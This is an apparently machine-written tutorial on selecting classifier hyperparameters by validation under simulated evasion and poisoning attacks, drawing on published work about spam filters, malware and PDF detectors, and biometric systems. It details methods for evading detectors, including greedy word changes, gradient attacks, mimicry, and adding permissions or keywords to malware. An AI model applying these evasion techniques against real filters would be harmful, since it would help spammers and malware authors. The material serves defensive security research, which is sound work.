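# Choosing Classifier Hyperparameters for Accuracy and Security: Validation Under Simulated Attack

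## What cross-validation measures and what an attacker changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Before training one, its designer must choose settings called hyperparameters, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on data held back from training. Validation under simulated attack adapts this method to classifiers that someone has a reason to deceive. The designer also alters the held-back data as an attacker would, measures how well each candidate performs on it, and chooses based on the scores for both the original and altered data. Researchers developed the method for spam filters, malware detectors and similar systems, where people can change a blocked message or program and try again.

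### Classifiers, hyperparameters and two kinds of error

A classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, that describe the input. A simple spam filter has one feature for each word in a fixed vocabulary, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

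If the score f(x) is zero or higher, the filter marks the email as spam. Training consists of finding the weights and the constant from examples whose class somebody has already labelled. One common method, the linear support vector machine (SVM), looks for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a benign one. The sum on the right grows with every training example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The squared weights on the left discourage the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training set. C sets the balance between the two terms. Logistic regression also produces a linear classifier but penalises errors with a smoother function.

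Training finds w and b, but the designer has to set C beforehand. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction between parameters, which the learning algorithm fits to the data, and hyperparameters, which are settings of the algorithm itself, such as the strength of regularisation or the maximum depth of a decision tree. The size of a spam filter's vocabulary and the score threshold for marking an email are also hyperparameters. In a neural network, hyperparameters include the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size, and according to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) these settings also affect how well the network withstands attack.

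A classifier of this sort can miss a malicious sample (a false negative) or flag a benign one (a false positive), and one error is usually worse than the other. Most people would rather delete an extra advertisement than lose a job offer to the spam folder. Accuracy, the share of samples classified correctly, counts both errors equally, and it is especially misleading when one class is rare. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious Android applications. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 96% of the time on this data.

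Lowering the threshold catches more malicious samples but also flags more benign ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate, the share of malicious samples caught, against the false-positive rate. To rank classifiers, a designer usually needs a single number from the curve, such as the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Suppose a validation set holds 1,000 benign and 200 malicious emails. If the designer sets the threshold so that the filter flags exactly 10 benign emails, and it then catches 180 malicious ones, its detection rate at 1% false positives is 90%.

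Another option is the area under the curve (AUC), which averages over thresholds. Where only low false-positive rates are tolerable, it makes sense to count only the area over that range. For false-positive rates up to 10%, this partial area is 0.1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that detects nothing.

### Cross-validation and bootstrapping

A classifier can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so the designer needs to compute the chosen measure on other data. The simplest way is to hold out part of the data, often a third, and test on that. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces this hold-out method to a 1931 psychology paper. For decades people used it and its descendants only to estimate error, and the idea of using them to select models dates from 1973 and 1974.

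A single hold-out set wastes data, and its result depends on which examples happen to land in it. K-fold cross-validation uses every example for testing once:

1. Divide the data at random into k parts of equal size, or folds. Five and ten are common values of k.
2. Set the first fold aside and train the classifier on the other k − 1.
3. Test it on the fold set aside and record the result for each example.
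4. Repeat with each of the other folds in turn.
5. Average the results over all examples.

To choose a hyperparameter, the designer runs cross-validation for each candidate value, keeps the value with the best average score, and uses it to train a final classifier on all the data. With five candidate values of C and five folds, this takes 25 rounds of training, plus the final one. Raschka recommends stratified folds, in which each class keeps the proportion it has in the full data, because otherwise a fold may contain hardly any examples of a rare class.

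To build a bootstrap training set from n examples, the designer draws n times at random with replacement, so some examples occur several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 0.368 as n grows, so a bootstrap sample from 10,000 emails contains roughly 6,320 different ones. The classifier trains on the sample and is tested on the 3,680 or so emails left over. The designer repeats this with new samples and averages the results. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979, and Raschka, citing a later book by Efron and Robert Tibshirani, advises that 50 to 200 samples are enough for a reliable estimate.

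Each classifier is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the average accuracy tends to be too low. The ".632 estimate" corrects for this by adding 0.632 times the accuracy on the left-over examples to 0.368 times the accuracy on the training sample.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets from the same population, not the error of the particular model the designer has just fitted. They found the same for data splitting and bootstrapping. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the folds' errors correlated. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time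 missed it 31% of the time.

These defects matter less for choosing hyperparameters, because the designer only needs to rank the candidates. Raschka gives the example of three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If all three estimates are ten points off in the same direction, the ranking stays the same. This argument depends on the error being the same for every candidate, and an attacker can make it differ between them.

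### The assumption an adversary breaks

Cross-validation and bootstrapping divide one set of collected data and treat some of the parts as future data. This works if the classifier's inputs in operation follow the same probability distribution as the collected data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in April 2014). In the notation of Bates and colleagues, the next example (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) comes from the same distribution P as the n examples already collected.

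Cross-validation assumes that future emails will follow the same distribution as the collected ones, and a spammer benefits from making that assumption false. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" because a filter has learned that "cheap" indicates spam. Resampling cannot put "che4p" into a test fold if spammers only began writing it after the designer collected the emails. A larger collection would not help either, because it would only bring the estimate closer to the true error under the old distribution, which the spammer's emails no longer follow.

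Roli and colleagues also describe a longer exchange between spammers and filter designers. In 2006 and 2007, spammers began sending their text as attached images, which text-only filters could not analyse. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with optical character recognition. Spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the images, so designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Roli and colleagues leave open whether this was because of the filters or because images cost too much to generate and send.

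The new distribution also depends on the classifier. If the designer changes C or enlarges the vocabulary, training produces different weights, and an attacker who knows something about those weights will pick different words to change. The designer therefore has to test each candidate against the attack that an attacker would make on it, because no single set of future emails gathered in advance would work for all the candidates.

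The content of legitimate email also drifts over the months as people write about new things, which makes old data a poor guide to new data. Unlike an attack, this drift would be much the same whichever filter was running. A designer can get some idea of its effect by training on older emails and testing on newer ones, but this doesn't show how a spammer would respond to the filter under test. Biggio and colleagues add that designers evaluate drift to learn whether the classifier recovers quickly after a change, whereas they evaluate attacks to find the serious ones before the classifier goes into use.

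Roli and colleagues therefore recommend a what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates attacks during development instead of waiting for real ones. They acknowledge that simulation does not cover aspects of the adversary that the designer failed to foresee, but it can make the next successful attack take more time and resources to devise.

### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can intervene at two points. An evasion attack manipulates an input after training so that the classifier misjudges it. Examples include the misspelled spam email and malware rewritten to look harmless. The attack changes the test data but not the training data, and it usually changes only the malicious part of the test data, since a spammer controls the spam but not other people's mail.

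Performance under evasion can be far worse than the ordinary estimate. Biggio and colleagues examined a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint together, using match scores for 517 users. At one reasonable setting, the ordinary test suggested that the system would accept 0.1% of impostor attempts. That rate rose to 10% when they simulated impostors with a perfect copy of the victim's face, and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Perfect copies are a severe assumption, and they acknowledge that it may be too severe. Still, the result is evidence against the common belief that an impostor would have to fake both traits.

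A poisoning attack manipulates the data from which a classifier learns. An attacker can influence those data if the system retrains on inputs it receives in operation. Roli and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that updates its stored picture of each user from recent images that it accepted with high confidence. An attacker claims the victim's identity and presents a series of printed faces, each a little closer to the attacker's own. The stored picture gradually shifts toward the attacker's face, until the system accepts the attacker without a printed face and increasingly rejects the victim.

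Evasion makes a cross-validation estimate unreliable because the test folds lack the altered inputs that the classifier will face. Poisoning does so because the training folds are cleaner than the data from which the deployed classifier will learn.

### Eight spam filters with the same score

Biggio and colleagues used spam filters to test whether evasion should change a designer's choice or only lower the expected performance. Their data came from TREC 2007, a public corpus of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in chronological order and tested on the next 10,000.

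The imagined designer has to choose among eight models, each combining either a linear SVM or logistic regression with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. Biggio and colleagues selected the words from the training emails by information gain, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about the class. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, because in spam filtering losing a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam email through.

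The simulated attacker knows everything about the filter, including its weights and threshold, and alters every spam email in the test set but none of the legitimate ones. The attacker inserts words typical of legitimate mail or disguises words typical of spam, choosing the changes that lower the email's score the most, up to a maximum number of words per email. Biggio and colleagues repeated the test with increasingly high maximums; a maximum of zero gives the ordinary test.

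In the ordinary test, the SVM and logistic regression performed very similarly at every vocabulary size, so a designer with only those results could have chosen any of the eight models. Under attack, all eight got worse at very different rates. Each model's score reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, meaning that the filter caught no spam even with a threshold loose enough to flag one legitimate email in ten. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did better than the other seven at every attack budget, and Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose it.

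Raschka's reassurance about shared errors does not apply here. If the attack had harmed every model equally, the ordinary ranking would have stayed the same. But it harmed some more than others, so models that were practically tied on clean data performed differently under attack. Choosing the more secure model sacrificed no noticeable accuracy on clean data in this case. In an intrusion-detection example in the same paper, however, the safer setting was slightly worse on clean data.

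Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, published in a journal in 2016, that a filter with fewer words may be just as accurate on clean data but easier to evade, because the attacker may need to change fewer words. This may explain the advantage of a large vocabulary. But vocabulary size cannot fully explain the results of the spam experiment, because the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse than logistic regression.

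The experiment used one corpus with one split into training and test emails, so it does not show how much the curves would vary from sample to sample. It also assumed the worst case, an attacker with complete knowledge of the filter. It matters more here that Biggio and colleagues chose the SVMs' regularisation parameter, C, by 5-fold cross-validation on the training emails, without any attack. They compared only the finished models under attack. Another value of C might have made one of the SVMs resist the attack for longer, but they did not test this.

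### The criterion A + λS

Biggio and colleagues concluded that designers should consider both accuracy and security when they select a model, but they gave no formula for combining the two. Zhang and colleagues gave one for a related problem, choosing which features a classifier should use. They select the feature set that maximises G + λS, where G is the estimated performance on ordinary data, S is the average number of changes a malicious sample needs to evade detection, and λ is a weight. They say they know of no way to estimate security against evasion without simulating attacks on the classifier, so a designer who wants to estimate S has to simulate attacks on each candidate classifier.

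Demontis and colleagues applied the idea to hyperparameters in 2017 and credited both earlier papers. For every candidate setting, the designer estimates the clean accuracy A by cross-validation or bootstrapping, using whatever measure suits the application, and then simulates attacks on the same validation data to obtain a security score S. The designer chooses the setting with the largest A + λS, where λ is a trade-off parameter. With a larger λ, the designer will give up more clean accuracy for a given gain in security, and with λ at zero the procedure is ordinary cross-validation.

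## Defining the attack and applying it to the validation data

A designer must decide what kind of attacker to simulate before computing the security score S. A filter that withstands a spammer who guesses at its vocabulary may fail against one who has a copy of the filter. The designer therefore states assumptions about the attacker, derives the attack from them, and applies it to the validation data separately for each candidate setting.

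### Specifying the attacker

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to get malicious samples past the classifier, to make it flag so many benign samples that the system becomes unusable, or to extract private information from it. An attacker may also care about one particular sample or, as is usual for a spammer who sends millions of emails, not mind which ones get through.

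The designer has to express the attacker's goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. For evasion, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) assumes that the attacker lowers a sample's score as far as the attack budget allows. They point out that if the attacker stopped just below the threshold, a slightly lower threshold would defeat the attack.

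The attacker may know some or all of the following:

- the training data, or part of it
- the features and how the system computes them
- the learning algorithm
- the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear classifier
- the classifier's decisions on samples that the attacker submits

To describe the attacker's capability, the designer specifies:

- whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both
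- whether the attack changes the proportions of malicious and benign samples
- which samples of each class the attacker controls, and how many
- which features the attacker can change, and by how much

The attack strategy follows from these assumptions. In the experiment with eight filters, the spammer has the trained filter and can change only a limited number of words, so the best strategy is to make the changes that lower each email's score the most. Access to the training data would not improve this attack.

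Some attacks can be simulated without such a calculation. For the face and fingerprint system, Biggio and colleagues assumed an impostor who knows the victim's identity but not how the system combines the two scores. They simulated a perfect copy of a fingerprint without making fake fingers, by replacing the impostor's fingerprint score with one from the real user.

### How much the attacker should know

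Demontis and colleagues compared attacks on an Android malware detector that assume different amounts of knowledge:

| Attack | What the attacker has | How the attacker chooses the changes |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | A general tool for disguising code | The tool applies its standard changes |
| Mimicry | The feature set and a separate collection of samples | Make malware resemble benign samples |
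| Limited knowledge | The same, plus the learning algorithm | Attack a substitute classifier |
| Perfect knowledge | The trained classifier itself | Attack the real classifier |

For the no-knowledge attack, they used DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to make their applications hard to reverse-engineer. This attack is realistic because anyone can buy the tool, and the designer can test every candidate on the same disguised files. But the tool doesn't target a classifier's weak points, so the test may show little difference between a secure candidate and an insecure one.

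In the mimicry attack, the attacker estimates a weight for each feature from how often it occurs in the two classes:

ŵₖ = p(xₖ = 1 | malicious) − p(xₖ = 1 | benign)

If 5% of malicious applications and 40% of benign ones request a certain permission, its estimated weight is −0.35, and the attacker adds it early. The formula doesn't use the candidate's hyperparameters, so again the designer needs to make the altered samples only once. This saves computation, but it leaves out an attacker who knows which features a particular candidate relies on. Demontis and colleagues also found that after many changes the malware had almost the same feature values as benign applications. No setting of the classifier can separate such samples, so the results of a mimicry attack with a very large budget depend more on the features than on the hyperparameters.

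A limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute classifier and computes the attack against it. Biggio and colleagues tested this on a detector that counts the keywords describing the objects in a PDF file. They trained the detector on 500 files and the substitute on only 100, labelled with the detector's decisions. Files computed against the substitute evaded the detector only slightly less often than files computed with perfect knowledge. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and a real attacker might have to work with less representative ones.

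This attack is more realistic than one with perfect knowledge, but the designer has to guess how much data the attacker has and whether the attacker can query the classifier. The score also depends on which samples are in the substitute's training set. To reduce this variation, Biggio and colleagues trained five substitutes for each split of the data and averaged the results.

Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier leaves the designer with less to guess. If the simulation finds the best attack, the result is also a lower bound on the classifier's performance against attackers with the same goal and budget. But few real attackers will know the classifier's parameters, so a designer who tunes against this attack may give up accuracy on clean data to prevent something that rarely happens.

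In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) warn designers not to rely on secrets they may be unable to keep. They advise assuming that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features. Designers who follow this advice would simulate an attack with limited or perfect knowledge rather than a weaker one, but would still have to choose between those two.

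Results from Zhang and colleagues support tuning against an attacker with perfect knowledge. They chose features by simulating attacks on the actual classifier, then tested the resulting classifiers against attackers with perfect and limited knowledge. In spam filtering, their feature sets did significantly better than ordinary ones in both tests. In PDF malware detection, the advantage was clearer against the attacker with limited knowledge, where it was statistically significant for most of the feature sets and budgets. At least in these two applications, preparing for the stronger attacker also helped against the weaker one.

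### A model of the attacked data

The designer also has to decide the overall makeup of the attacked data. Some spammers may alter their emails while others send them unchanged, and a large spam campaign may raise the share of spam. Biggio and colleagues represent this with three variables: the features X, the class Y, and a flag for whether someone has manipulated the sample.

They use the letter A for this flag, which has nothing to do with the clean accuracy A in A + λS. In the formulas below, T (for "tampered") replaces it. T is 1 for a manipulated sample and 0 for an untouched one. The model is then:

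p(X, Y, T) = p(Y) · p(T | Y) · p(X | Y, T)

The first factor gives the proportions of malicious and benign samples, the second gives the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and the third describes the features of manipulated and untouched samples. The distribution of features within a class is therefore a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, T = 1) · p(T = 1 | Y) + p(X | Y, T = 0) · p(T = 0 | Y)

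Biggio and colleagues assume, as in ordinary cross-validation, that future data resemble the collected data, except for samples that the attacker has changed.

The designer models the training data and test data separately. In the spam experiment, the probability p(T = 1 | Y) that a sample of class Y is manipulated is 0 for both classes in the training data. In the test data it is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and the class proportions don't change. A poisoning attack would change the model of the training data instead. To simulate several kinds of manipulation at once, the designer can use a separate flag like T for each kind.

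A change in p(Y) can change accuracy, which depends on the proportions of the two classes, but not the detection rate or the false-positive rate, since each uses samples from only one class.

### Building attacked sets from ordinary folds

There is usually no formula for the distribution of manipulated emails. Biggio and colleagues therefore approximate it with a collection of simulated ones. Their algorithm starts from pairs of training and test sets made by cross-validation or bootstrapping. If the attack affects a set, the algorithm builds a replacement for it in these steps:

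1. Divide the original set into benign and malicious samples. These are the pools of untouched samples.
2. Apply the simulated attack to make pools of manipulated samples for each class that the attacker controls.
3. Draw a class from p(Y).
4. Draw the flag T from p(T | Y) for that class.
5. Draw a sample at random from the matching pool, leaving it in the pool so that it can come up again.
6. Add the sample and its class to the new set, and repeat from step 3 until the set has the desired size.

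Suppose a test fold contains 1,000 legitimate emails and 200 spam emails, and the designer expects spammers to alter 60% of their spam. Then p(Y = spam) is 1/6, p(T = 1 | spam) is 0.6 and p(T = 1 | legitimate) is 0. A new set of 1,200 emails will contain, on average, 1,000 legitimate emails, 120 altered spam emails and 80 unaltered spam emails.

The number of distinct attack samples depends on how the designer makes them. If the attack turns each spam email into one altered version, 200 spam emails yield at most 200 distinct attack samples, and a larger test set will only repeat them. If the simulation can produce any number of new samples, the designer can skip the pool and generate one whenever T is 1.

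The procedure must also change if attack samples depend on one another. In some poisoning attacks, the attacker chooses each sample based on those already injected. In that case, Biggio and colleagues add all the untouched samples first, then the attack samples one at a time.

For ordinary evasion, the designer rarely needs the random draws. If the attacker alters every malicious sample and the class proportions stay the same, the designer can replace each malicious sample in the fold with its altered version. This avoids the extra variation that comes from drawing some samples twice and others not at all. Demontis and colleagues replace samples this way when they choose hyperparameters.

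### The validation loop

To compare candidates under evasion, the designer adds an attack to ordinary k-fold cross-validation:

```
divide the data into K folds

for each candidate setting h:
    for each fold k:
        train classifier f with setting h on the other K − 1 folds
        score f on fold k                        → clean[h, k]
        for each attack budget m:
            copy fold k
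            for each malicious sample x in the copy:
                replace x with attack(x, f, m)
            score f on the altered copy          → attacked[h, k, m]
    average clean[h, k] over the folds           → A for setting h
    average attacked[h, k, m] over the folds, for each m
```

Each candidate has one clean score and one attacked score for each budget. The designer must then combine the attacked scores into S. All candidates should use the same folds, so that differences between their scores don't come from different data splits.

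The attack uses `f`, the classifier just trained with this setting on these folds. If the designer selects features from the data, this selection should also happen inside the loop, using only the training folds. Otherwise information from the test fold influences the classifier.

A designer who measures the detection rate at 1% false positives sets the threshold using the benign samples in the fold. The attack doesn't change those samples, so the threshold stays the same at every attack budget. An attacker who minimizes the score makes the same changes whatever the threshold is, so the designer can compare many thresholds without running the attack again.

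### The greedy attack on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with features that are either 0 or 1, the designer can find the best attack exactly. The attacker starts with a malicious sample x and looks for an altered version x′ that has the lowest possible score and differs from x in at most m features:

minimise w₁x′₁ + … + w_d·x′_d, subject to |x′₁ − x₁| + … + |x′_d − x_d| ≤ m

The constant b doesn't appear because the attacker cannot change it. Switching feature i from 0 to 1 adds wᵢ to the score, which helps the attacker only if wᵢ is negative. Switching it from 1 to 0 subtracts wᵢ, which helps only if wᵢ is positive. A useful switch therefore lowers the score by |wᵢ|.

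The score is a sum, so the effect of one switch doesn't depend on the others. The attacker therefore gets the largest total reduction by going through the features in order of decreasing |wᵢ|, making each useful switch and stopping after m of them.

As an example, take a spam email that contains "cheap" and "offer" and two filters with a vocabulary of five words:

| Word | In the email? | Weight in filter P | Weight in filter Q |
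|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | yes | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| offer | yes | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| meeting | no | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| regards | no | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| winner | no | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Constant b | | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Filter P gives the email a score of 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 and marks it as spam. The word with the largest weight is "cheap", so the spammer disguises it first, and the score falls to 0.5. The spammer next inserts "meeting", which lowers the score to −1.0, and the email gets through after two changes.

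With a larger budget, the spammer would insert "regards" (−2.1) and then disguise "offer" (−3.1). "Winner" has a positive weight but doesn't occur in the email, so the attack doesn't change it.

### Why each candidate needs its own attack

Testing every filter on emails altered to evade just one of them saves time but can give misleading results. In the scores below, the middle column shows filter Q's scores for the emails the spammer made to evade filter P, and the last column shows its scores under an attack computed for Q.

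| Words changed | P, attack on P | Q, attack on P | Q, attack on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −2.1 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

A spammer who attacks filter Q directly needs to disguise only one word, "offer". The reused emails reverse the true ranking and make filter Q look more secure, because it fails at the fourth change while filter P fails at the second. This happens because the first three changes are to words that matter to filter P but have little weight in filter Q.

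Reused samples therefore tend to make the model they came from look worse than the others. This bias is probably greatest for candidates that differ most from that model, which are often the ones a designer hopes to learn about.

Attacks can differ greatly depending on the classifier they target. Demontis and colleagues computed perfect-knowledge attacks on an ordinary SVM, an average of 50 SVMs and an SVM with limits on its weights. The attack on the ordinary SVM had about a 90% probability of changing one feature, a function call that reads the text of a phone message. The probability was 4% for the average of SVMs and less than 0.03% for the SVM with limited weights. The attacks on the ordinary SVM mainly added features, while those on the SVM with limited weights tended to remove them.

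Limited-knowledge attacks also use a substitute, but the attack samples should still be generated separately for each candidate. In the PDF experiment, the attacker trained new substitutes for each detector and labelled their data with that detector's decisions. A designer who simulates limited knowledge should do the same for each candidate.

### Gradient attacks on non-linear classifiers

In a non-linear classifier, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so sorting the weights is no longer enough. If the score changes smoothly with the features, the attacker can compute its gradient ∇f(x), which gives the slope of the score for each feature. The attacker then takes small steps of size t in the direction in which the score falls fastest:

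x ← x − t · ∇f(x)

If a step takes the sample further from the original than the budget allows, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attack stops when further steps no longer noticeably lower the score.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere. A common non-linear classifier is the SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an input by its distance from the training examples xᵢ:

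f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Training sets the numbers αᵢ and b, and the designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. The gradient is:

∇f(x) = −2γ · Σ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) · (x − xᵢ)

If γ is large, the exponential is almost zero except very close to a training example. At a squared distance of 4, it is about 0.14 for γ = 0.5 but far below one trillionth for γ = 10. The score is then nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient is of little use in guiding the attack. This means that γ, which the designer is trying to choose, can affect how well the simulated attack works.

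Neural networks can cause the same difficulty. If the network's output passes through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, the gradient contains the factor f(x)·(1 − f(x)). When the network classifies a file as malicious with an output of 0.999, this factor is about 0.001.

The search can also end in a local minimum, where the score is lower than at all nearby points but still high enough for the classifier to detect the sample. A much better attack may exist elsewhere, but the gradient doesn't lead to it.

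In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks seemed much more robust than SVMs, but for most of the malicious files the search had stopped after a few steps because the score was flat. They then added a term rewarding similarity to known benign files to the quantity that the attacker minimises. This term drew the search out of the flat regions, and both the networks and an SVM with an RBF kernel (γ = 1) became much easier to evade. Against the linear SVM, the extra term made the attack less effective because it led the search along a less direct path.

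Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem by starting the search from two places. They also pose a slightly different problem, looking for the smallest change that gets a sample past the classifier. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the malicious sample itself.
2. While the classifier still detects the sample, take steps that lower its score.
3. Once the sample gets through, take steps that bring it closer to the original, and return to step 2 if the classifier detects it again.
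4. Stop when the distance no longer falls noticeably or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.
5. Repeat the search from the nearest sample that the classifier accepts as benign.
6. Keep whichever successful result is closer to the original.

The search from the malicious sample may get stuck in a flat region before it evades the classifier. The search from the benign side starts with a sample that already evades the classifier, so it has a successful result from the start, although that result may be far from the original malicious sample. Zhang and colleagues expect the better of the two results to be at least a good local minimum, but they do not claim that it is the best possible attack.

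Their search measures how many changes are needed to evade the classifier, whereas a fixed-budget attack measures the classifier's performance after a set number of changes. Zhang and colleagues prefer the fixed budget for limited-knowledge attacks, because a sample that only just evades the substitute classifier will often fail against the real one. The attacker therefore does better to use the whole budget to push the substitute's score as low as possible.

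The measure of distance also affects the result. The sum of absolute changes suits an attacker who prefers to change a few features a lot, while the sum of squared changes suits one who prefers to change many features slightly.

A gradient step may also change a word count by 0.3, but word counts must be whole numbers. For such features, Zhang and colleagues select those with the largest slopes, try a permitted change to each one separately, and keep the change that helps the attacker most. Classifiers such as decision trees have no useful gradient. The designer can attack them by trying many altered samples and observing the scores, but this takes much longer.

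### Changes that an attacker can make

An attack that changes feature values is useful only if a real email or program can have those values and still do what the attacker wants. In PDF files, it is hard to remove an object without damaging the file but easy to add one, because the format allows new versions of a document to be appended to the old one. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker increase keyword counts but never reduce them. Even with this restriction, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, whatever the value of C, so tuning C alone would have gained the designer very little.

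Restrictions of this kind can change which candidate is most secure. Suppose the spammer attacking the two spam filters can only add words. Inserting "meeting" and "regards" lowers filter P's score from 2.5 to −0.1, so the email gets through. The same insertions lower filter Q's score only to 1.3, and adding other words would not lower it further. Filter Q is therefore more secure against this spammer, although filter P was more secure when the spammer could also disguise words.

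The rules for what an attacker can change are more complicated for Android applications. An attacker can safely add a permission to an application's manifest, the file that lists its components and the permissions it needs, but removing one may stop the application from working. The attacker can also add a web address to the code by putting it in a method that never runs. If the detector examined only code that can run, this trick would fail, and the attacker would have to alter working parts of the program.

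Removing features from the code is possible but risky. For example, the attacker can encrypt a web address and decrypt it while the application is running. Hiding a function call is harder, because the code that hides it may look suspicious and a mistake can make Android shut the application down. Demontis and colleagues therefore let their simulated attacker add any feature but remove only those that come from the code. They treat each change as independent, but acknowledge that a real attacker may struggle to make many changes without breaking the malware.

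With some features, an attacker may know which values he wants but not how to build a file that has them. For example, if each feature counts a short sequence of bytes, changing one byte alters several features at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the simulated attacker to changes that existing tools can make to real files. This may miss the strongest attack on the features, but it guarantees that the altered files exist. Biggio and colleagues instead suggest having the attacker alter the real file after every gradient step to bring its features as close as possible to the values the step produced.

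If the designer allows impossible changes, the security score will include weaknesses that no attacker can use, and the designer may give up accuracy to remove them. If the designer rules out a change that attackers later learn to make, the score will overstate the classifier's security. Either mistake can also lead the designer to choose the wrong candidate, as the example of filters P and Q shows.

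### Splitting the data by time

Random folds mix old and new samples, so a classifier may train on a type of spam that didn't yet exist when some of its test emails arrived. In operation, it always classifies samples newer than its training data. A chronological split reproduces this by training on older samples and validating on newer ones.

For their intrusion-detection example, Biggio and colleagues had about 1.7 million legitimate network packets collected over five days. They trained the detector on the first 20,000 packets from the first day and tested it on the first 20,000 from the second day, plus 205 malicious packets from another source. All the malicious packets went into the test set because the detector learned only from traffic assumed to be normal.

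The designer can replace the random folds with several chronological splits, for example by training on January and validating on February, then training on January and February and validating on March. Each time, the designer applies the simulated attack to the validation month. The clean score then includes the effect of ordinary drift, and the further drop in the attacked score is due to the attacker's response to the classifier. However, early splits have less training data, and the oldest samples are never used for validation.

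### Computing cost

The computation needed for the attacks grows roughly in proportion to candidates × folds × malicious samples per fold × budgets × steps per attack. Suppose a designer compares 9 candidates in 5 folds, with 1,000 malicious samples per fold, 20 budgets and 100 gradient steps per attack. Ordinary cross-validation would involve training 45 classifiers. The attacks add 90 million gradient steps, and starting each attack from a second point as well doubles this to 180 million.

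The greedy attack on a linear classifier takes far less computation, because the designer sorts the weights only once after each round of training. A run with a budget of 20 changes also covers every smaller budget, since the first 5 changes are the same whether the attacker may make 5 or 20. The designer can therefore record the score after each change instead of running the attack separately for each budget.

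Total computing time can depend even more on the number of candidates than on the time each attack takes. Zhang and colleagues built up their feature sets one word at a time, testing every remaining word at each stage. Going from an empty set to 499 of 500 words requires testing about 125,000 feature sets, each in five folds and with its own attacks. To keep the computation manageable, they had already reduced the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500. They argue that the extra time may not matter much, since designers often select features before the system goes into use.

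Zhang and colleagues also looked for a measure of security that needs no simulated attacks. One candidate was weight evenness, which is 1 if all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size and 0 if a single feature has all the weight. An attacker should have to change more features if no single feature matters much. They trained 200 linear classifiers on different samples and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and the average number of changes needed for evasion.

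They suggest that weight evenness fails because it ignores how the data are distributed and which changes the attacker can make. Filter P has a weight evenness of 0.73 and filter Q has 0.53, which agrees with their ranking when the spammer can both add and disguise words. When the spammer can only add words, the ranking reverses even though the weights are the same. The 200 classifiers may also have been too similar for a relationship to show, so the experiment doesn't prove that evening out the weights is useless. But it gives a designer good reason not to use weight evenness in place of S.

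## Turning attack results into a security score

The designer can reduce the attacked scores from the validation loop to a single S by using the score at one attack budget, averaging over several budgets, or taking the worst score across several attacks. The designer can also count how many changes an attacker needs. These options can rank the same candidates differently.

The table below gives invented detection rates at 1% false positives for three malware detectors, P, Q and R, which are unrelated to the five-word spam filters above. The budget is the maximum number of features the attacker may change in each malicious sample.

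| Budget | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

### One budget or an average over several

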